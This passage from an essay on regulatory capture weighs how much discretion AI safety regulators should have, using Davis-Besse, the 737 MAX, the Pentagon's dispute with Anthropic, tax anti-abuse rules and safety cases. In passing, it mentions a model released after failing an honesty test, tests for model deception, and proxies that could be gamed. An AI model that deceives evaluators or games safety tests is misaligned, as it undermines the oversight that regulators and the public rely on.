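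In the main version of the model, nobody pays a bribe, because Congress has already made bribery unprofitable. The public loses through the clumsier contracts instead. An agency without scandals may therefore still be expensive if legislators who feared capture gave it clumsy rules.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that opposing pressure groups will keep an official honest. Her power lies in hiding information, so a group can exploit that power only if the group benefits when information is hidden. In one version, environmentalists want a polluting factory to produce less, and Congress orders less production when it knows little about costs. Both the environmentalists and the company then want the official to keep quiet, and better-organised environmentalists can even increase the company's profit. But when environmentalists want a company to install cleaner equipment, they need Congress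 to know how cheaply the company could do so, and they have nothing to gain by bribing the official.

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. If the same companies influence Congress, it may not want to make concealment less valuable. Their main model also leaves out political punishment, because officials in it can only reveal or hide genuine proof and so cannot invent a reason to harm a company. An official who assesses companies' characters could invent one.

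### What would prove capture

It is tempting to infer capture from the result, since some company benefits from nearly every decision. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars have yielded to this temptation for decades. They define capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Somebody who alleges it should therefore do three things:

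- State what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry deliberately acted to cause the move, effectively enough to explain a good part of it.

Much of the famous evidence for capture fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission's supervision of railways was "almost entirely nominal" and it would come to share the railways' view of business. Writers have since quoted his letter as proof that the railways had captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected. Moss and Carpenter also report that a closer study found no evidence of improper pressure behind a 1927 decision not to open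 more radio frequencies, which scholars had long blamed on quiet pressure from established broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting the full standard for proving capture, but they consider the proof that the airlines caused the policy incomplete. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that "the fault lies with the discretion the agency has".

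Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture by asking whether the public would be better off without the regulation. Suppose a safety programme prevents $10 billion of harm and costs $4 billion. If industry influence wastes $3 billion of the benefit, the public still gains $3 billion, so the capture is weak. If influence wastes $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion, and the capture is strong enough to justify abolishing or completely replacing the programme. They suspect that most agencies suffer at worst from weak capture, and that companies now try to loosen regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors.

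Weak capture can still be a good reason to limit discretion. The definition compares a captured agency with no regulation, but someone deciding how much discretion to give officials has to compare the agency with the best rule available. If a simple rule would have been worth $5 billion in this example, an agency worth $3 billion is a poor choice, even though it is better than no regulation.

### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

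In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid leaking from cracked tubes had eaten through six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

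The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect these tubes by 31 December 2001 or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March, when it already planned to shut the reactor down for refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

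The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part" by a desire to reduce FirstEnergy's costs. He thought the agency had informally begun to demand "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant. He also found that the December deadline had no scientific basis. The staff had chosen it because it gave operators about five months, and they could not defend it when asked why it was any safer than 1 January. Even a sensible deadline is partly arbitrary, so an official who has to justify the exact date is likely to lose the argument.

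Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for the whole Commission that the findings were mostly "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The staff had agreed unanimously that a short delay raised no significant safety concern, and the cracks were the size and type they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion when the agency made the decision. He accepted only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and understood FirstEnergy's temporary precautions better. An official from the inspector general's office then told ENR, an engineering magazine, that the report had not accused the staff of sacrificing public safety.

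Meserve was right that it is unfair to judge the staff by a hole they didn't know about, but they might have discovered it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but had not recognised what this meant or fully informed their colleagues. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer throughout the years when the lid was probably corroding, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Mowshowitz wants officials to consider how trustworthy a company is, but the NRC did that here and misjudged FirstEnergy.

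GAO also criticised how the NRC had decided on the delay. The agency had no guidance on when to close a plant, so it used its guidance on changes to operating licences, which it did not always follow. It underestimated the risk, but even this estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. It took more than a year to publish its rationale. In 28 years it had ordered only one operating plant to close, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep. GAO recommended specific guidance for such decisions, but the NRC said its existing guidance was sufficient.

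In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million. The company therefore acted deliberately to get the delay, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss require for capture. But deceiving officials is different from winning their loyalty, and one delay, for about half the time FirstEnergy wanted, is not a consistent pattern. The evidence points mainly to error by the NRC, with some timidity about closing a plant without certain proof. Bell (2004), the inspector general, recorded that NRC management had acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its oversight of the plant in April 2000, well before the negotiations over the deadline.

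### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf while the manufacturers pay their salaries. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its unit for this work when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79.

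Two new 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS to make small adjustments at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and made it much more powerful, but key FAA engineers did not know this. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

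The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the most critical inquiry, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

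After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

Some inquiries condemned the system, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA had followed its certification process. Boeing's concealment also explains much of what went wrong. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the agency might have believed them even with far more staff.

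Overload is therefore part of the explanation, along with engineering error, but the evidence of capture is stronger than at Davis-Besse. Boeing repeatedly pressured its employees who acted for the FAA, and FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts more than once. By Carpenter and Moss's definition this looks like weak capture, since few people would argue that passengers would be safer without aircraft certification. The evidence does not show that capture caused the crashes. The managers who overruled specialists about rudder cables were not deciding about MCAS, and many officials who might have objected to MCAS did not know what it could do.

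### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most prominent dispute over political punishment in AI involves the Pentagon's power to designate a company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage or subvert, and Congress did not create the power for AI safety. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

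Anthropic won one case in August 2026, when a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. It lost the other on 25 September, when a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

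The government's reason has some basis, since a military that relies on a model in an emergency has cause to worry if the supplier can change how the model behaves and has already said which uses it opposes. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this by buying from someone else. A designation goes further because it marks the company as a danger. Every developer that trains and updates its own models can influence them, so that ability alone can't explain why officials singled out Anthropic. Anthropic stood out because it insisted on limits, which the government might describe as evidence of risk and Anthropic as protected speech. An official could have written much the same justification whether they wanted to punish a critic or sincerely feared interference.

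This is close to what Mowshowitz feared when he imagined an administration refusing Elon Musk a permit, but here the power came from procurement law, so leaving discretion out of an AI safety statute would not have prevented it. Governments can also use contracts, export licences and investigations against a company they dislike, and the June 2026 executive order gives officials another chance to choose favourites by letting them select trusted partners. A safety regulator with broad discretion would add to these powers, and might be especially convenient to misuse because outsiders would find it hard to contradict a refusal on safety grounds.

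The litigation put the government's reasons before judges, and one court found them unconstitutional. But Anthropic can afford to fight two cases at once. A small developer might drop its objections as soon as an official hinted at a designation, leaving no ruling to study.

### Companies' influence on AI policy

Most of the research on capture in AI concerns attempts to influence laws, since few countries have had an AI regulator long enough for anyone to capture it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study published by RAND, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it, or make it emphasise some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 their advocacy, ten their influence over academics, and nine their management of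 information. The study is a useful record of what well-informed people suspected in 2024, before the first American state laws on frontier models, but it did not measure whether companies succeeded in shaping policy.

Companies have since spent larger sums, and done so more openly. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the political group Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The group opposes candidates who favour stricter state laws on AI and chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI bill, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry is divided about regulation, but companies on both sides can afford campaigns on a scale that most people affected by AI cannot.

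New York's bill shows how hard capture is to prove. As passed by legislators in June 2025, it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text much closer to California's law. The amendments moved the bill towards what the companies wanted, but Hochul may reasonably have wanted companies to face similar requirements in both states and doubted that the higher fines were necessary. Nobody has shown that the lobbying changed her mind, so the case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

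European companies and their American competitors had another kind of opportunity when independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, complained that model developers had attended special workshops with the drafters while other participants had less direct access. The drafters needed to know how developers test and secure their models, so the developers were the obvious people to ask. This was the dependence on industry information that McCarty described, and it began before officials had any text to enforce.

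### Capture of the written rule

If companies can influence the people who write laws, replacing an official's judgment with a detailed rule may only change when they exert that influence. Carpenter and Moss allow for this by defining capture as something that can happen "in law or application". Some of Stigler's evidence came from precise rules. In the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take business from railways, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so did not compete with the railway between stations. An inspector with a scale could have applied these limits honestly and still protected the railways.

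Stigler compared the states and found that those with many trucks on farms tended to allow heavier loads. So did those where the average railway journey was long and trucks were less of a threat to the railways. States with better roads also tended to set higher limits, which suggests that the rules served a public purpose too, because heavy trucks did damage weak roads. Somebody who read only the Texas statute might have taken it for an ordinary safety or maintenance rule.

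The law that governed Boeing's relationship with the FAA is a more recent example. Boeing and other aerospace companies had lobbied for more delegation, and in October 2018, a few weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress passed an act that made it harder for the FAA to take work back from manufacturers' representatives. Strengthening the agency's control after the crashes required another act, which Congress passed in December 2020, whereas an official who had made the same mistake at her own discretion could have changed her practice in a day.

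Companies can also come to defend a captured rule. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile companies no longer wanted changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because newcomers would have to pay as well. Carpenter and Moss object that a rule may survive because of inertia, the many obstacles to passing a new law, or public support. Their objection makes capture a less certain explanation, but any of these causes would still make a bad rule hard to remove.

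Captured rules are harder to see in some ways but not in others. Anyone could read the Texas load limit, while outsiders waited more than a year to learn why the NRC had let Davis-Besse keep running. But the reason for a published rule's content can stay hidden, especially when the favour is an omission. If lobbyists persuade legislators to write an AI law that doesn't cover models used only inside a company, no official makes a decision about those models that a journalist could question or a court could review.

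Captured discretion can also be hard to undo. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines for about forty years, and it took an act of Congress in 1978 to end its control over which airlines could enter the market. The airlines it excluded knew they had lost something. An AI company that loses a permit will also know, and may go to court, as Anthropic did. But people whom an unsafe model might harm in a few years have no such warning, whether a lobbyist weakened the rule or a friendly official waived it.

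## Ways to limit discretion without removing it

A legislature that worries about capture can let an official use her judgment but limit what she may decide. Economists have studied such arrangements since 1977, when Bengt Holmström analysed what they now call the delegation problem, in which someone in charge has to leave a decision to an agent who knows more about it but wants something slightly different. *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) explains that flexibility lets the agent use her information, while restrictions limit how far she can follow her bias. The theory covers cases where the person in charge can't tie the agent's pay to her choices and can only decide which choices to allow.

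### Free choice within bounds

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test each new AI model before releasing it. Some models need 20 days of testing and some need 120, with every figure in between equally likely, and only the official in the permit office can tell how many a model needs. She is too friendly with the developers, so if she can choose freely, she always orders 20 days too few. Let the loss from a wrong decision be the square of the error in days, so that an error of 20 days is four times as bad as an error of 10. The legislature's options then compare as follows:

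| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 70 days for every model | 833 |
| Official chooses freely | 400 |
| Official chooses, but at least 40 days | 293 |
| Official chooses, but at least 50 days | 317 |

Even this official does better than a fixed period, because she knows much more than the legislature. A minimum of 40 days works better than either a fixed period or full discretion. It changes her decision only for models that need less than 60 days, and those models need 40 days on average. For all other models, the legislature still benefits from her knowledge. A minimum of 50 days does slightly worse than one of 40, because the models it affects need only 45 days on average.

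If she ordered 40 days too few, the best minimum would rise to 60. At 50 days too few, the legislature would do best to impose 70 days on every model and ignore her. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general condition that the best limit is whatever the person in charge would choose knowing only that the limit applied. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) finds that letting the agent choose freely within a single range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person in charge.

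Members of the World Trade Organization have limited discretion over tariffs. They promise not to raise a tariff above an agreed maximum, but they may charge less, and many do. Amador and Bagwell explain the difference by political pressure, which only the importing government can observe. In their account, a government charges the maximum when its own manufacturers press it hard and less when they put little pressure on it.

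An AI official could be too lenient under one president, and her successor could be too harsh on companies that the next president dislikes. *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* (Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, 2024) models rival factions that take turns in power. In this model, the best mandate for an executive agency has both a minimum and a maximum, but a single fixed policy is better if the bias or the disagreement between factions is large enough. Laussel and Long (2019) found that greater uncertainty about the state of the world justifies wider bounds. AI safety is very uncertain, which supports wider bounds, but it is also increasingly partisan, which may support a fixed policy.

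The official may also need an incentive to gather information. In the example, if she hadn't studied a model, she would order 50 days of testing, which is 20 fewer than the average model needs. Ball and Gao show that it can be worth forbidding the decision an uninformed agent would prefer. If the law ruled out tests of between 45 and 55 days, she would have to choose a shorter or longer one, and would have more reason to examine the model first.

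All this assumes that the legislature knows roughly how biased the official is, and that her decision is a point on a scale. Choosing a number of days fits the second assumption better than deciding whether a company is honest. The bounds are also rules, so lawmakers have to keep them up to date.

### A purpose test behind the rule

Tax authorities have long fought creative compliance, and many now have a general anti-avoidance rule. Britain's, which dates from 2013, leaves the detailed tax rules in place but lets officials cancel the benefit of an abusive scheme. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, must first show that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of the arrangement, and then that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. Relevant considerations include the policy behind the tax rules, whether the scheme involved contrived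 or abnormal steps, and whether it was meant to exploit a gap in the rules.

Parliament limited this discretion in several ways. HMRC has the burden of proof and must follow a procedure involving an independent advisory panel before it can act. Three panel members consider each case and normally give an opinion within 60 days of receiving the material, according to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*. The opinion isn't binding, but a court has to take it into account. The panel also approves HMRC's guidance, so officials can't redefine abuse on their own.

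A regulator that can fall back on a purpose test can make its main rule less strict. In the invented example of project approvals, a regulator that could cancel the approval of anyone who games the rule would not need to lower the limit from 60 to 40 for everyone. But HMRC can use the British test only against taxpayers who exploit an under-inclusive rule. The test doesn't help an honest taxpayer whom an over-inclusive rule catches by accident.

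A 2022 case exposed another weakness. When a company controlled by a few people lends money to one of its shareholders, it owes tax on any of the loan still outstanding nine months after its financial year ends. A company known as Z had lent £10.8 million to its director and majority shareholder. Shortly before the tax fell due, he repaid Z with money borrowed from one of Z's subsidiaries. The GAAR Advisory Panel (2022) found that the arrangements "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the law and tried to exploit a shortcoming in it, but still concluded that they were a reasonable course of action.

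Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time* reports that the panel thought the failure to cover loans within a group was such "a big and obvious matter" that the anti-abuse rule could not fill the gap. The panel also noted that the steps were not contrived and that the subsidiary had charged a commercial rate of interest. So the more obvious a gap is, the harder it may be to treat someone who uses it as abusive. The government later changed the tax rules themselves. Its note on the change, *Close company shareholders* (2024), describes chains of loans and repayments between related companies. The change denies relief for repayments in such schemes from 30 October 2024, two and a half years after the panel's opinion.

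Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) predicted that HMRC would be so afraid of an embarrassing defeat before the panel that it would rarely use the rule. The panel's first opinion in a taxpayer's favour came in 2022, so the tax profession doesn't seem to have captured it. But HMRC chooses which cases to refer, and if it feared defeat it would refer only those it was sure of winning. The GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) ruled against a scheme for disguising pay as recently as July.

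Canada's experience has been less encouraging. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian parliamentarians that the country's rule against tax avoidance was "notoriously difficult to apply" and that academics generally thought it had not worked as intended. Canada made the rule easier to use in 2024. Officials previously had to show that avoiding tax was the primary purpose of a transaction, but Canadian Accountant reports that they now need to show only that it was one of the main purposes. The witness thought it was too early to tell whether the changes would affect court decisions.

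Under a similar clause in an AI law, a regulator could have challenged xAI's exception for coding models by arguing that the exception's main purpose was to let xAI release a model that had failed the honesty test. OpenAI might have welcomed a purpose test in February 2026, when it cited the purpose of its safeguards to explain why it had not applied them. A tax authority can collect unpaid tax years later, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. An AI regulator would therefore have to apply the test before release, when it has the least evidence and the company is most eager to proceed.

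### Principles that harden into rules

Schuett and colleagues would let the amount of discretion change over time. A law might begin by requiring frontier systems to be "safe and secure", and later require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol. Some requirements could become specific sooner than others, and some could be rules from the start. For instance, a legislature could already set a deadline for reporting accidents, even if nobody can yet define an adequate test for deception. For each of nine safety practices, Schuett and colleagues consider how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it.

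Their recommendation that regulators oversee developers closely is hard to reconcile with their assumption that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They answer that regulators find it easier to judge a company's practices than to prescribe them, and that governments should urgently build up expertise. The first point looks optimistic, given that German supervisors only had to judge the banks' models and still missed the bias.

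Bank regulation in Britain is another warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority relied heavily on broad principles. Its internal review of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that suffered a run in 2007, found that the regulator had supervised the bank badly, with too few staff and too little checking. In 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". His concern is similar to Mowshowitz's worry about bad faith, although much of the fault at Northern Rock lay with the supervisors.

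The plan also depends on knowledge growing faster than the technology changes. Anthropic stopped naming particular tests in its policy as it learned more about testing, which suggests that knowledge may not grow that fast. Perhaps only some requirements will ever become fixed rules, such as those for protecting model weights, where regulators can copy established practice in computer security.

Someone also has to decide when to write the rules. An agency can delay indefinitely and has reason to, since every draft will annoy someone and established developers may prefer a vague principle they have learned to satisfy. If the agency does act, it will probably copy what the largest developers already do, and a newcomer with a different but equally safe method will have to switch. To prevent delay, the 2024 model bill would have given the agency 12 months to define "extremely high-concern" systems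 and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying them. Mowshowitz wanted the bill itself to include at least a provisional definition. He compared the lack of one to the blanks OpenAI and Anthropic had left in their own frameworks at the time.

### Starting gently and escalating

John Braithwaite, one of the two researchers who watched the nursing-home inspections, and Ian Ayres proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that officials should respond to how a company behaves instead of guessing what kind of company it is. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid with persuasion at the base. If persuasion fails, officials send a warning, then impose a civil penalty, then prosecute, then suspend the company's licence and finally withdraw it. When the company starts to cooperate, officials return to milder measures. Most cases should end near the base, because companies know they could lose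 their licence. The Australian Taxation Office adopted a pyramid of this kind in the late 1990s.

Suppose relaxed supervision costs a company $1 million a year in precautions and paperwork, and strict supervision costs $3 million. A company under relaxed supervision can save its $1 million by ignoring the requirements, but if officials catch it, they supervise it strictly the following year, which costs it an extra $2 million. Ignoring the requirements therefore loses money on average if the chance of being caught is more than half. A careful company stays under relaxed supervision without having to convince anyone of its good character.

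The threat has to be believable, though. Gujarat's officials usually took no further action even against extreme polluters, and America's nuclear regulator almost never ordered a plant to close. Officials may be even more reluctant to withdraw a licence from an AI company whose models run in hospitals, banks and the armed forces. A pyramid therefore needs mid-level penalties that officials are willing to use.

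Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme also depends on companies caring about how they will be supervised later. Stricter supervision next year would do little to deter a developer that believes its current model will decide who dominates the market. And if the first violation could be catastrophic, officials can't start with persuasion. The scheme therefore suits late safety reports and sloppy testing much better than a developer about to release a model that can design weapons.

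Officials who deal with the same company for years and are free to be lenient are easy to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted to bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would have access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. If the group became too friendly with the company, a rival group could compete for its place.

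The Midas Project does a weak version of this job for AI. It can read frameworks and safety reports, but when it argued about whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, it had to rely on published wording and news stories. With the access that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, it could have examined the test results. But some of those results would include ways to attack real systems, so a government would have to vet the group's staff and restrict what they could publish. A group that depends on the government for access may become less willing to criticise it. Laffont and Tirole's model also implies that outsiders help only if they want the hidden information to come out.

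### Safety cases

On 6 July 1988 the night crew on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, killing 167 people. The platform had a permit system meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but workers had been using it loosely.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator have to submit a safety case. British law has required this since 1992. In it, the operator identifies what could cause a major accident, explains how it controls each danger, and argues that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It can't run the installation until the regulator has accepted the case. On Cullen's recommendation, the government also moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which also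 promoted oil production.

A safety case requires the company to convince officials that its installation is safe, whereas under a rule officials have to find something the company did wrong. Officials still use judgment, but they apply it to an argument about a particular installation, so they can point to the weak step if they reject it. The company can choose its own methods, which avoids demands like rear exits for Schaefer's cinder-block lunchrooms, but it has to revise the argument when the installation changes. The North Sea has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, though such disasters are too rare for this to be strong evidence that safety cases work.

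The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before, and a competent one should have found the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not told its customer how many remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for more than thirty years, which led people to treat the safety case as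 paperwork. He suggested calling such documents "risk cases" and keeping them short, so that writers would look for dangers and others would read them.

This resembles creative compliance, except that BAE didn't have to exploit a gap in the wording, because producing a document was enough to meet the requirement. An AI regulator could easily collect hundreds of pages of the same kind, particularly now that a model can write a fluent safety argument in minutes. The regulator could guard against this by having its own staff try to refute the argument, and by asking developers to state in advance which test results would make them withdraw it.

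Karnofsky described a long period when Anthropic could show neither that a model's risk was low nor that it was high. In that situation, a rule that forbids dangerous models lets the developer proceed, because nobody can prove the danger, while a regulator that requires a convincing safety case has to refuse. Anyone who thinks the possible harm is catastrophic will consider this the main attraction of safety cases. But if the model is in fact harmless, the requirement will keep it off the market for as long as the uncertainty lasts.

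### Power to tighten but not to waive

If the law lets officials add safety requirements but not waive them, an official who is tempted to do favours can't do much damage. British workplace inspectors, for example, can issue a prohibition notice to stop an activity they believe risks serious injury, even if the company has broken no specific rule. The company can appeal, but the notice usually stays in force during the appeal.

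The 2024 model bill also favored stricter control in at least three places, as Mowshowitz reported. Each year, the agency would have had to check whether its thresholds were adequate and correct them if they weren't, but it would have had no matching duty to remove unnecessary ones. If the agency made a definition or scoring rule stricter, a court could not have weakened it without clear and convincing evidence that weakening it would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. In an emergency, the President could have suspended permits, seized model weights or halted AI development generally for up to a year, and Congress would have had to approve any extension.

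In the testing example, this means setting a minimum but no maximum, which suits a legislature that is sure its officials will err towards leniency. The evidence from Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX supports that fear, as does the earlier calculation about project approvals, in which the loss from a wrongly granted exception became very large as the stakes rose.

If an agency can tighten limits but not loosen them, they will tend to become stricter over time. Suppose an agency reviews the limit of 60 for risky projects every year and recommends raising or lowering it by 3 points, more or less at random. If only the reductions can take effect, the limit will fall to about 45 in ten years, and honest firms will lose a quarter of their safe projects although nothing has become more dangerous. Mowshowitz wanted the agency to review each year whether thresholds were "adequate and necessary", so that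 it would also drop those that no longer made sense.

An official who can tighten rules but not relax them can still use that power to hurt a company. If a President resents a developer's chief executive, the power to halt the developer's work is enough to punish the company. Established companies may also lobby for requirements that only they can afford. A legislature could reduce both dangers by making each new restriction expire after, say, 90 days unless a separate body confirms it. The official could still act overnight but couldn't keep a restriction in force alone. Rules could still be relaxed through the slower, public procedure for amending them.

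### Panels, appeals and conflicts of interest

The model bill also relied on procedure to keep officials honest. Three judges, picked at random from a pool, would have reviewed each permit application with help from private technical evaluators, normally within 60 days. The judges could have approved the application, refused it, imposed conditions or asked for revisions. Senior officials would have been barred from owning shares in AI companies and from lobbying the agency for three years after leaving it.

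Random selection makes it hard for a company to cultivate the right judge in advance, and a hostile administrator can't steer an application to a judge who also dislikes the company. Three judges deciding by majority also make fewer mistakes than one, provided their mistakes are independent. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all come from the same industry or depend on the same evaluators, they will tend to be wrong together, and most of the improvement will disappear.

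A company that lost could have gone to a fixed appeal board, which could reconsider the case from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this "structurally backwards". Criminal courts give defendants repeated protection because their priority is to avoid convicting an innocent person. He argued that the priority here should be never to let anyone train or release a dangerous model by mistake, but the bill gave companies several chances to win their case.

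A simple calculation illustrates his objection. Suppose the panel, the board and the court each reach the wrong answer 10.4% of the time, independently, and a developer needs only one of them to approve a model. All three would refuse a safe model only about once in 900 cases, but a dangerous model would have a 28% chance of approval. That is worse than if a single judge had decided alone, so the appeals more than cancel the benefit of using a panel. A real court would probably review the law and defer on the technical question, so the true chance of approving a dangerous model should be lower than 28%, but it would still be higher than without any appeal.

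Mowshowitz would have preferred looser requirements and fewer attempts. Another option is to allow appeals against approvals as well as refusals. Robins, the reader whose comments Mowshowitz printed, praised the bill for giving a second person in the agency legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough. If every approval had to pass a second review by an equally reliable body, the chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model would fall to about 1%, but the chance of wrongly refusing a safe one would rise to about 20%. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a wrongful refusal.

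Even with appeals, a developer facing random panels can't learn what a particular judge expects, because it will probably get different judges next time. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone would design a cooperative process this way. Random panels avoid the repeated contact that can produce friendships, but such contact also helped inspectors in Gujarat understand individual plants.

### Private regulators that compete

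*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes giving much of the discretion to private regulators. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses companies that show they can achieve it. Every AI developer has to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, such as detailed rules, inspections or software that monitors models as they run. The government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

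Letting companies choose among private regulators under public oversight would help with expertise, since a private regulator could pay the salaries that AI researchers command. It would also help keep regulation up to date, because a regulator could change its methods quickly and would lose customers if it kept pointless ones. England and Wales already regulate lawyers in a similar way, with a public board overseeing several regulators and some law firms able to choose between them.

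However, a developer might choose a regulator because it is lenient. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, gave up its national bank charter and moved from the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months. Congress abolished the Office after the financial crisis.

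An experiment in Gujarat, by some of the same researchers who studied the state's inspectors, suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just inside the legal limit regardless of what they measured. The researchers randomly assigned some auditors to plants, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked a sample of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and their plants reduced their pollution. But if a government randomly assigns private regulators to developers, the developers can no longer reward the regulator with the best methods by choosing it, which removes much of the competition between regulators.

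The government would also need outcomes it could measure. It can count traffic accidents, so it would soon notice if the self-driving cars overseen by one private regulator crashed more than others. But a lenient regulator of frontier models might look as good as a strict one for years, because the government can't count catastrophes that haven't happened. In the meantime, officials would have to judge both by proxies such as test scores, which the regulators could learn to game on their customers' behalf. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill left the government more control. It made private audits a condition of a permit but left the final decision to the agency.

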